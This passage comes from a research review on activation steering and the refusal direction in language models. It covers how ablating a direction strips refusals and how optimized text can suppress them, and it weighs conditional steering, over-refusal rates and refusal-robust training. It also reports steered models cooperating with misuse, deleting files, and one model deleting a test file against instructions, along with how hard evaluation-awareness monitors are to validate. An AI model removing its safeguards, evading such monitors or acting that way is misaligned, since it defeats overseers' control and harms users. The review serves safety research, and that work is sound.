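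Probes can rely on such differences. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that classifiers trained to detect malicious prompts depended mainly on instructional phrasing and particular trigger words, and did poorly once the researchers controlled for these patterns. A probe that separates AdvBench from Alpaca may therefore be detecting mostly wording rather than harm.

The causal results are harder to explain this way. If a direction captured only the style of AdvBench, there would be no obvious reason for adding it to make a model refuse harmless requests, or for ablating it to stop refusals. There is also some evidence of transfer between sources. One of Joad and colleagues' two directions from WildGuardMix removed most refusals in a pool drawn from four datasets, though the other removed few.

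The tests across languages show that the refusal direction doesn't depend on particular English words. But they don't separate harm from the other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, because a translated prompt, such as a German one in PolyRefuse, keeps the purpose and much of the structure of its English original.

The largest remaining gap is format, since most experiments use a single, direct request in an ordinary chat. A stricter test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and length, as Ifebi and colleagues did, and present both as direct requests, questions about a document, code comments and later turns in a conversation. Researchers would extract a direction from one format and source, ablate it in all the others, and compare the results with those from ablating each setting's own direction. If ablation worked about equally well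 everywhere, similarity between the prompt collections could not explain the transfer. If it failed only in some formats, adding the direction in those formats would help show whether the later layers still respond to it.

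## What separates directions that carry over from those that fail

For most behaviours researchers have tried to steer, a difference-in-means vector works on average but shifts the model's behaviour too little or in the wrong direction on many inputs. This happens even when the inputs come from the same dataset as the examples used to extract the vector. Several studies have looked for measurements that predict which vectors will work, and these measurements can help explain why the refusal direction carries over so widely.

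### The record of failure

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested vectors from 40 datasets in two chat models, Llama-2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of the datasets concern traits and opinions, such as a preference for small immediate rewards over larger delayed ones. Every question has two possible answers, one of which shows the trait. The researchers measured a model's propensity for the trait by comparing the logits of the two answers, which are the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

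propensity = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(answer without it)

They then added the vector at seven strengths, some of them negative, and fitted a straight line to the average propensity at each strength. Steerability is the slope of that line. If the propensity is −1 at strength −1, 1 at strength 0 and 3 at strength 1, the steerability is 2.

The same calculation for a single question shows whether the vector moved the model's answer in the intended direction. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which means the vector made the trait less likely. A positive average can hide this. For example, if 60% of the questions have a slope of 3 and 40% have a slope of −1, the average is 1.4.

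Some of the variation came from how the answers were labelled. Vectors often worked better when the answer with the trait had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" instead of "No", and the label that worked better differed between datasets. This happened even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words in the examples used to extract the vectors. Balancing keeps the label out of the average difference, but later layers can still respond to the vector differently depending on the label in the prompt. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

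Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, for example by adding a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts were mostly easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. On average the effects were smaller under the new prompts, particularly in Qwen, but a rank correlation doesn't measure this because it compares only the order of the datasets. For several traits, the vectors transferred poorly.

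Vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. The correlation between the difference in propensity and the transferred effect was weak, at −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. This pattern is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model toward something it would not otherwise do.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one of the two models tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Steerability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and the data than on the model. This fits the finding that refusal is easy to control in chat models from many developers.

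More recent work has found similar problems in freely written replies. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.42 million steered replies, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three chat models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. A language model labelled each reply a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently, understeered if the concept was missing, and oversteered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently. The labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600 replies.

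Between 10.7% and 23.2% of the replies were successes, depending on the model and on how the researchers extracted the vector. These rates appear to cover every strength tried, including some far too weak or too strong, so a vector with a carefully tuned strength would do better. But the success rate was also low at each individual strength, and no single strength suited most concepts. Some concepts went from understeered to oversteered within a narrow range, others had a wide range that worked, and the strengths that worked differed from concept to concept.

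Surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, were the hardest to induce even though they are easy to see in the text, with success rates of 7–15%. The rates were 13–30% for discourse features, such as asking a clarifying question, and 13–27% for personas, topics and overall style.

### Agreement and separation

A steering vector is an average over examples, so it may fail when those examples have little in common. Braun (2025) tested this with Llama-2 7B on 36 of the multiple-choice datasets in a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The share of questions on which steering moved the model's answer the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

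For each training question, the activation difference is the activation with the trait's answer filled in minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector is the mean of these differences. Braun's first predictor, directional agreement, is the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector.

For example, the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1) have the mean (4, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it. The differences (1, 4) and (1, −4) are just as long, but their mean is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with it. Their large second components cancel out, leaving a short vector that resembles neither difference.

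Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Braun also measured the ratio of the individual differences' length to the steering vector's length, which averaged about 2 in the datasets that were easiest to steer and more than 4 in the hardest. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, their average cosine similarity to the vector would be 1 divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 in the easiest datasets and less than 0.25 in the hardest. By this estimate, even in a dataset that is easy to steer, a typical example's difference points about 60 degrees away from the vector.

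The second predictor is how well the vector's direction separates activations with the trait from activations without it. Braun measured this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((v₁ + v₂)/2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' average components along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of those components. If the averages are 8 and 2 and both variances are 4, d′ is 6/2 = 3. If both variances are 36, the groups overlap heavily and d′ is 1. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer and tended to have higher agreement.

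This index's use of the steering direction matters. Braun also trained classifiers to separate the two groups, and the classifiers found other directions with almost no overlap, even in datasets where steering worked badly. This result is weak because Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups in its training data when there are more entries than examples.

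Neither correlation shows that agreement or separation makes a vector reliable, and another of Braun's experiments gives reason to doubt that agreement does. Braun extracted vectors with seven kinds of prompt, some of which added an instruction to show or avoid the trait, or several worked examples of it. Vectors for the same trait had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they performed about equally well on average. With every kind of prompt, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of the questions.

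The instructions and examples considerably raised the agreement among the training differences, but the vectors did not improve, as they should have if agreement itself produced reliable steering. One possible explanation is that repeating the same instruction adds the same component to every difference, even if that component has little to do with the trait. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Braun tested all the vectors on questions in the original format, without instructions. Braun treats the findings as correlations and suggests a common cause, namely whether the model represents the behaviour along one consistent line. If so, better training prompts can't make a vector reliable for a behaviour that the model represents in a more complicated way.

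### Reading activations with the logit lens

A direction may also fail because the model's final scoring step does not use it. Researchers can check this with the logit lens, which applies that step directly to an activation from an intermediate layer. The result shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

Suppose the final step scores "Europe" by the first entry of an activation and "Asia" by the second. For the activation (2, 5, 0), the scores are 2 and 5, so the logit lens gives "Asia". Adding (4, −3, 0) changes the scores to 6 and 2, so the answer becomes "Europe". Adding (0, 0, 5) changes neither score. It can still affect the answer if a later layer uses the third entry, but the logit lens gives no evidence that it will.

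In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens to predict steering effects for 24 concepts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Billa measured how often the logit lens already gave the right answer at each layer, and used the highest rate as the concept's score. Billa then computed a difference-in-means vector for one answer, added it to the model's activations on prompts that called for the other, and measured how much more probable the first answer became.

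In five models, the rank correlation across concepts between the score and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Much of this correlation comes from concepts for which both values are close to zero. Among concepts for which the logit lens was right more than 10% of the time, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B and between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. The score is therefore good for identifying concepts that a vector can't steer, but in some models it is much less useful for ranking the rest.

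The correlation also depends on comparing similar tasks. Billa first tried a more varied set, including arithmetic and analogies, with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers. The correlation there was 0.18 and not statistically significant. This limits what we can learn from the logit lens about behaviours as different as refusal, truthfulness and assertiveness.

Billa also applied the final scoring step to the steering vector, to measure how highly it scored the target word. This score correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models, somewhat less than the first measure did. It helps explain why steering had almost no effect for even and odd numbers, even though the logit lens gave the right answer fairly often, at 27%. That vector scored more than 13,000 other tokens above the target word, whereas the vector for continents ranked its target third.

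As with truth, probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether adding a vector would steer the model. On a separate set of five tasks, trained probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but vectors added at early layers had no effect. Vectors for concepts with higher logit-lens scores also tended to have larger effects relative to how much they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 in three models.

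Billa's evidence on refusal is limited to 80 prompts on one model with a billion parameters. It compares layers instead of concepts, and it measures how well each layer separates harmful from harmless prompts instead of using the logit lens. Steering had stronger effects at layers with better separation, with a rank correlation of 0.945 over eight layers. But both quantities rose with depth, and anything else that rises with depth would also correlate with the effect, so the test does not show that the refusal direction works because it is aligned with the output.

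Fan and colleagues predicted whether steering would succeed from the first few tokens of a reply. They compared the activations for these tokens with and without the added vector, and trained a classifier to predict whether the whole reply would be understeered, successful or oversteered. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the three outcomes equally. The direction in which the later activations moved was more informative than how far they moved.

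When the classifier guided the search for a working steering strength, with up to 20 attempts per prompt and concept, the search succeeded about 98% as often as an exhaustive one while generating about 11% as much text. But the classifier needs a vector and the start of a steered reply, so it can't be used to explain why some behaviours are easier to steer than others.

All four studies add vectors, and some also subtract them, but none tests directional ablation. Their predictors therefore provide little evidence about whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour, which is the more unusual property of the refusal direction.

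### Possible reasons for refusal's breadth

Some directions may carry over because training teaches the model to give much the same response to many different requests. Labunets's fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation: ablation had less effect when refusals opened in more varied ways. The experiment changed the training data, so it is closer to causal evidence than the correlations above, but it covers only one small model.

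A stereotyped response is probably not enough to make a direction carry over. When a system prompt tells a model to refuse everything, its refusals are presumably as repetitive as ordinary ones, but the directions researchers extracted for these refusals did not reliably suppress them. Some kinds of transfer also do not require a stereotyped response. Bad medical advice has no standard wording, yet a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model removed most of the misalignment in two others trained on different data.

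The refusal direction may instead work broadly because it lies close to a shared decision about whether to refuse. Refusal directions are similar across categories of risk, which suggests that they share such a decision. Billa's results on one-word answers also suggest that steering is easier closer to the output.

Being close to the output can't be the whole explanation, because Fan and colleagues found that surface features were the hardest to steer. Capital letters may be a special case, since they require changing nearly every word, whereas a refusal often depends on how the reply begins. A direction that only favoured particular English words would also be unlikely to control refusal in Thai or German, where refusals normally begin with different words. The refusal direction more likely acts after the model has combined its reasons and before it selects the wording.

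Intervening on the refusal direction can change a model's response without changing its judgement of harm, which is causal evidence about what the direction does. The claim that directions carry over to more contexts when they are closer to the model's decision still rests on correlations and on comparisons between behaviours. No one has yet moved the decision to a different point in a model and measured whether the direction becomes less general.

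Good separation between harmful and harmless requests could also explain the result. Braun's correlations support this, as does Ivanova's finding that a model refused less often in languages where the two groups overlapped more. But the general truth direction steers badly even though it separates its two classes well.

The evidence that separation makes a direction effective is purely correlational, and the separation may be exaggerated because the usual harmful and harmless prompts come from different sources. Researchers could extract one direction from these prompts and another from closely matched pairs, then compare how well each controls refusal. If the matched pairs gave a lower d′ but an equally effective direction, separation would not be the cause of the effectiveness.

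Diverse source data can help in a more limited way, by averaging out what is specific to each topic. Suppose each topic's activation difference is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a topic-specific part of length 3, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. A direction from one topic has cosine similarity 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with the shared part. Averaging over nine topics reduces the length of the topic-specific part from 3 to 1, which raises the cosine similarity to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If there is no shared part, averaging does not produce a useful direction.

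Experiments with different source data only partly fit this picture. Mixing kinds of refusal generally improved suppression, and training truth probes on many datasets improved detection. But a direction from one selected set of harmful requests, all from a single dataset, suppressed more refusals than the average mixture did, and the truth direction from all domains steered worse than the domain-specific ones. These experiments give causal evidence of how the choice of data affects the direction researchers find, but they do not explain why the model has a broadly effective direction.

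Refusal is also binary and easy to score, which might make steering look more successful than it is. But Tan and colleagues used only two-answer questions with automatic scoring, and many vectors still failed, which is strong evidence that this isn't a sufficient explanation.

Scoring each response only as a refusal or an answer can hide variation in how strongly the vector pushes. If a request needs a push of 2 before the model refuses, pushes of 3 and 9 both count as one refusal. Reversals are harder to miss, because a harmless request that the vector pushed away from refusal would still get an answer. When adding the direction makes a model refuse all or nearly all harmless requests, as in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector can't have pushed many of them away from refusal.

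Some of the contrast with other behaviours comes from how researchers choose directions. Arditi and colleagues selected each model's direction by how well it controlled refusal, while Tan and colleagues used one layer per model for all 40 datasets and always took the activations at the answer token. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the selected direction suppressed refusal far more than ablating vectors from two other places. Only the ablated vector changed, so this is causal evidence that selection matters.

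Selection doesn't fully explain why some directions carry over and others fail. Tan and colleagues checked every layer on separate questions and found that the best layer was nearly the same for most datasets, so choosing a layer for each trait would probably have helped little. A direction selected using English prompts may also fail in Thai.

The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. In this account, training teaches the model to respond similarly to many harmful requests, the model comes to handle them through a common decision, and a search guided by behaviour finds a direction that controls that decision. Separation and agreement would then be signs of this structure rather than causes of it.

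This account could be tested with a behaviour other than refusal. Researchers could train models to ask for clarification in response to many unrelated triggers, using one fixed sentence in some models and varied sentences in others. They would extract a direction from a few triggers in each model, then test whether ablating it also stops the clarification requests on the remaining triggers. If a stereotyped response makes a direction broad, ablation should carry over much better in the models trained on the fixed sentence. Varying the number of triggers would show whether a common decision develops only when many different triggers lead to the same response.

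### How the behaviours compare

The table summarizes how well directions for different behaviours work in new contexts. The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies used different models, measures and ways of choosing directions. "Untested" means that none of the studies described so far included a test in a new context.

| Behaviour | Detection | Induction | Suppression | Selectivity |
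|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harm | Good in most languages; doubtful in some low-resource ones | Strong across topics and most languages | Strong across topics and most languages; weaker under one safety prompt | Good on most benchmarks, but TruthfulQA scores fall; mostly untested outside English |
| Refusal on instruction | Untested | Unreliable, even with several directions | Failed in Llama; unclear in Qwen | Poor in Qwen, where many replies became incoherent |
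| Truth | Good across factual domains; poor on new kinds of lying | Tiny gains with domain-specific directions; a slight loss with the general one | Untested | Untested |
| Emergent misalignment | Untested; directions are similar across topics but not formats | Worked in the original model with a set of four directions | Strong between some advice datasets; a direction from insecure code made misalignment worse | Unclear; removing the four directions during training also blocked the narrow task |
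| Typical persona or style vectors | Varies with the trait and with the character the model plays | Works on average, but up to half of the inputs move the wrong way | Untested; ablation reduced sycophancy in its original context in one small study | Limited; strong pushes make replies incoherent |

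## What broad directions mean for safety controls

A developer can use a direction that controls refusal across many topics and languages to change a model's safety behaviour easily, without retraining, but anyone else who can alter the model's activations can weaken that behaviour just as easily. Arditi and colleagues use the same experiments to argue that current safety fine-tuning is brittle and to illustrate how knowledge of a model's internals can lead to practical control.

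### Who can use the direction

Developers of open-weight models publish all the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and change its activations. The developer can't observe this or recall the copy, and whoever runs the model also chooses its system prompt. People who use a model through a website or programming interface only send and receive text, so they can't edit the activations, which stay on the developer's servers.

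Arditi and colleagues argue that their finding doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing model weights, because researchers already knew that fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards. They add that the risk of misuse could become significant as models improve. Refusal training may still discourage casual misuse of an open-weight model, but it can't be the only protection if the model would be dangerous without it.

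A closed interface doesn't fully remove the weakness, because text can also change the component along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues tested this in Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful requests. The component stayed high when they added random text to a request, but text optimized to prevent refusal lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. With the optimized text, the attention heads that contributed most to the direction attended less to the request and more to the added text. This result comes from a single piece of optimized text in one small model, and they did not test any proprietary models.

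The developer of a closed model can add protections around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists several meant to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons, including real-time classifiers, a bug bounty programme and security against theft of the weights. Weight security matters here because a thief would have the same access as the user of an open-weight model.

### Steering toward refusal

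Because additive steering also shifts the activations for harmless requests, a push strong enough to make a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse ordinary ones. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) proposed adding the refusal vector only when a second vector detects a certain kind of request. (This is not the Lee team that surveyed the linear representation hypothesis.)

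For an activation h, a condition vector c and a refusal vector v, the method computes

h′ = h + f(s)·a·v

Here a is the strength and s measures how closely h aligns with c. In the basic version, s is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between h and c. The function f is 1 if s exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose c is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. The activation (4, 3) has a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8 and receives the push, while (1, 3) has a similarity of about 0.32 and is unchanged.

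To find a condition vector for harm, the researchers generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories and paired them with harmless prompts from Alpaca. They tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca prompts. The table shows the refusal rates for three of their seven models.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused: before → after | Harmless prompts refused: before → after |
|---|---|---|
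| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without the condition, the same refusal vector increased refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts. With the condition, the three models refused more harmful prompts than an unsteered Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

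Even a small rate of mistaken refusals can matter when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests and one in 1,000 is harmful. At the rates for Qwen, the service would refuse about 91 of the 100 harmful requests and about 2,200 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so 96% of its refusals would be mistakes.

The trigger can also fail badly on unfamiliar prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that conditional steering reduced accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K to 0% in every model tested. Llama-3.1-8B refused most of the problems because they fell on the harmful side of the threshold. Lee and colleagues could not have detected this failure in their own test, because they took their harmless training and test prompts from the same collection.

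The trigger's firing rule may explain part of the failure. In both this replication and Lee and colleagues' experiment with Hermes 2 Pro, the trigger fired when similarity was below the threshold. Under such a rule, the model refuses any prompt that differs enough from one familiar group, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

Broad refusal can be useful when a developer wants a model to stick to one subject, as a health assistant might. Lee and colleagues reversed the comparison so that models refused everything outside a chosen subject. The models also refused requests in categories absent from the training data, such as gambling and financial advice. The method worked better when the chosen subject was clearly distinct from the others. Combining rules that added refusal for some subjects and removed it for others could make the added refusals less reliable.

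To judge a trigger fairly, researchers need to separate its errors from the side effects of the refusal vector. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of collateral damage, applies plain and conditional steering with the same refusal vector at the same strength, so any difference in side effects comes from the trigger.

### Monitoring

A monitor uses a probe to flag requests or replies, so a false alarm need not lead to a refusal. But the probe can detect only what its training examples had in common. In the earlier example, the probe (1, 1, 1) separated true from false statements in all three domains. If truth in a fourth domain affects only a fourth entry, the probe gives every statement there a score of 0. Testing the probe on the first three domains would not reveal this failure.

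A monitor also needs a threshold, which may not transfer even when the direction does. In the low-resource languages Aziz and colleagues tested, harmful requests scored lower than in other languages, so a threshold set in English could miss many of them despite a high AUROC.

Anthropic's tests of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a situation is a test, show that a monitor can be hard to validate. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a difference-in-means probe built from prompts that did or did not present a situation as a test. Anthropic compared the probe with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the tool, although both clearly flagged some of the same transcripts. If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, nobody can directly observe whether it has recognized the test, so the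 disagreement doesn't show which method was wrong.

A set of known features can also miss a problem. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify any. The description tool produced references to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE latent for awareness of a grader. They suspect that their SAEs were too small to learn one. A monitor built only from the latents they had found would have missed this sign, though other latents associated with rule-breaking were active.

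### Training refusal to survive ablation

Several training methods try to make refusal depend less on one direction. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes removing the refusal direction from the activations for harmful requests during some training steps. The model is still rewarded for refusing, so it must learn to refuse without that signal. Because training keeps changing the activations, the method recomputes the direction at regular intervals. Nothing is removed from the activations when the finished model is in normal use.

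*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) presents a similar method, DeepRefusal, but its results differ on one design choice. In Llama-3-8B, a single direction that stayed fixed throughout training gave a better balance between robustness and general ability than directions recomputed during training or separate directions for each layer. The model remained vulnerable to attacks when training removed the direction too rarely, and refused too many harmless requests when training removed it too often.

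The over-refusal may occur because a model without its usual signal has to rely on other signs of harm, such as the topic or particular words. Harmless requests about the same topics share those signs. The training data therefore needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as well as ordinary ones.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by repeating the process. After researchers identify one refusal mechanism, they disable it and train the model to refuse by other means, then disable all the mechanisms identified so far and train again. The training set includes 5,000 harmful prompts, plus harmless prompts from Alpaca and XSTest. To keep the model from refusing everything, they train it to reproduce the original model's helpful replies to the harmless prompts.

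In engineering, a system fails closed if it stays in a safe state when a part breaks. A model with three separate routes to refusal, each sufficient alone, would fail closed if an intervention removed one or two of them. But if all three routes led to one later decision, a direction at that point could still disable them together. Training against known directions can't rule this out, and testing against only those directions will overstate the defence's strength, so researchers need to search for new directions after training.

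Another option is to use more varied refusals, which weakened the effect of ablation in Labunets's experiments, but only in one model with a billion parameters. None of these methods can guarantee the safety of an open-weight model, since someone with the weights can also continue training it. They may make refusal harder to remove, but the comparison of recent models with their predecessors suggests that this has not happened consistently across developers so far.

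### Steering in system cards

Anthropic has used concept directions to test its models before release, partly to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) and later cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, researchers suppressed directions related to evaluation awareness and measured whether behaviour worsened. They also steered with other concepts.

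| Model | What researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Suppressed evaluation awareness | Misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 8–9% on one test and stayed at 0% on another |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Suppressed evaluation awareness | One of four vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Suppressed refusal | No significant change in scores on two sets of biology questions |
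| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Suppressed evaluation awareness | Moderate increases in misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Amplified a latent for unsafe code | A search for login credentials became less likely, because the model refused |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Amplified positive emotions | Less deliberation and more destructive actions |

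The Sonnet 4.5 test with the largest effect used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. Without steering, the model said it might be in a test in more than 80% of them and never took the misaligned action. Suppressing any of the chosen directions reduced such remarks, but many of the directions produced few or no misaligned actions. Ten random SAE latents at the same strength produced none. Random disturbance alone therefore doesn't easily explain the misaligned actions, although the highest rate comes from the most effective of several vectors.

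Anthropic acknowledges other explanations, including that a vector might combine awareness of a test with ethical behaviour, so suppressing the vector would reduce both. Steering might also impair reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually precedes such actions. The researchers adjusted the steering strengths by hand and excluded garbled transcripts, but subtler damage to the model's reasoning could have remained.

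In Opus 4.6, suppressing one of the vectors almost completely stopped the model from saying that a blackmail scenario might be a test. A tool for interpreting activations still detected frequent signs of unspoken awareness. Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero, but this doesn't show how the model would act if it believed the situation was real, because it was still partly aware of the test.

Anthropic's refusal experiment had a narrower purpose than those of Arditi and colleagues. It tested whether a tendency to refuse was hiding the model's knowledge of biology, and the unchanged scores gave no evidence that it was. The experiment didn't measure whether the model refused fewer harmful requests, so it doesn't show that a single direction controls refusal in a large proprietary model.

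The Mythos Preview experiments show that a concept's name can be a poor guide to the effect of steering with it. Amplifying the latent for unsafe code made the model less likely to search for credentials, because it refused. Suppressing the latent also made the search less likely, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misaligned action and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and its negative connotation.

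Steering the model with emotion vectors for peaceful or relaxed states increased destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, while vectors for frustration and paranoia reduced them. A developer who added a calm direction to improve the tone of replies could make an agent more dangerous without noticing any change in ordinary conversation. The effects of individual latents also often changed during post-training, so test results from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

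Researchers can check steering better on a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code with type hints, which label the kinds of data involved, during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model act during an evaluation as if it were deployed, and the researchers could check this by looking for type hints in its code, without interpreting activations. The Opus 4.6 tests reused some of the study's prompts, but it is still an assumption that results from a model trained for the purpose carry over to a commercial one.

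*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness changed safety behaviour in several open models, but in different ways. The choice of control vectors may also matter. According to a secondhand account on gentic.news, a replication of the Opus 4.6 method found that vectors unrelated to evaluation changed behaviour as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did, even though the researchers had checked that steering did not ruin general abilities. In Anthropic's own tests, random vectors had much smaller effects than the most effective evaluation-awareness vector. If the replication holds up, researchers will need many control vectors for every new model.

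### Shallow training or feasible control

The success of ablating the refusal direction isn't enough to show that safety training is shallow, as some readers conclude. Removing a component throughout a model is a powerful intervention, and even a deeply rooted behaviour might depend on a signal that ablation can remove. Safety training is shallow only if it changed little beyond the step from recognizing harm to declining a request.

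Some evidence is consistent with the idea that training only adds a refusal step. Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests while leaving its representation of harm largely intact. In preliminary experiments, Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction didn't seem to change a model's personality or its behaviour outside refusal. But if other desirable behaviour that comes from training survives ablation, training did more than add a refusal step. A useful test would compare how easily researchers can remove refusal with how easily they can remove other trained behaviours, such as following instructions, when the side effects are equal.

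Others see the direction as evidence that developers can control models from the inside. To control refusal this way, developers need the direction to keep working in situations nobody has tested, and they need a trigger that can limit it to the right requests. The direction must also still work after further training, or developers must be able to find it again. The broader claim about control also requires comparable directions for other behaviours. The results for truth are discouraging, and those for evaluation awareness are mixed.

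Concentrating refusal in one direction makes it easy both to control and to remove. Developers might be able to keep the control while making refusal harder to remove if training created several independent routes to it. Adding a direction for any one route could still make the model refuse, while ablating that direction would leave the other routes in place. However, a monitor that reads only one route would become less reliable.

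### Tests before relying on a control

A developer who plans to rely on a direction should first fix its strength, trigger and threshold, then test it in contexts that were not used to choose them. For refusal, the tests should cover requests inside documents and code, later turns of long conversations, and languages in which the unsteered model rarely refuses. They should also cover different reasons for refusing, such as danger, missing information and conflicting instructions. The prompts should come from several sources and include harmless requests that match the harmful ones in topic and structure.

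In each context, researchers should test both induction and suppression, even if the planned control uses only one. Testing suppression shows how much protection the model would lose if someone removed the direction. Researchers also need to read the replies, because an incoherent answer or a statement that the model doesn't understand the language can be mistaken for a refusal.

To check that a direction is selective, researchers should run tests that resemble the intended use, such as tests of an agent's actions or of a mathematics tutor's work on mathematics problems. If a calm direction made an agent more likely to delete files, exam scores would not show it. Researchers should also compare the results with those of many unrelated vectors at the same strength, and repeat the tests after every update to the model.

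Tests need many prompts to rule out rare failures. If a control never fails on n independent prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A control that passes 100 prompts could still fail 3% of the time, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. This bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, so 3,000 successes in English chat do not establish the failure rate in Bashkir or in an agent's code.
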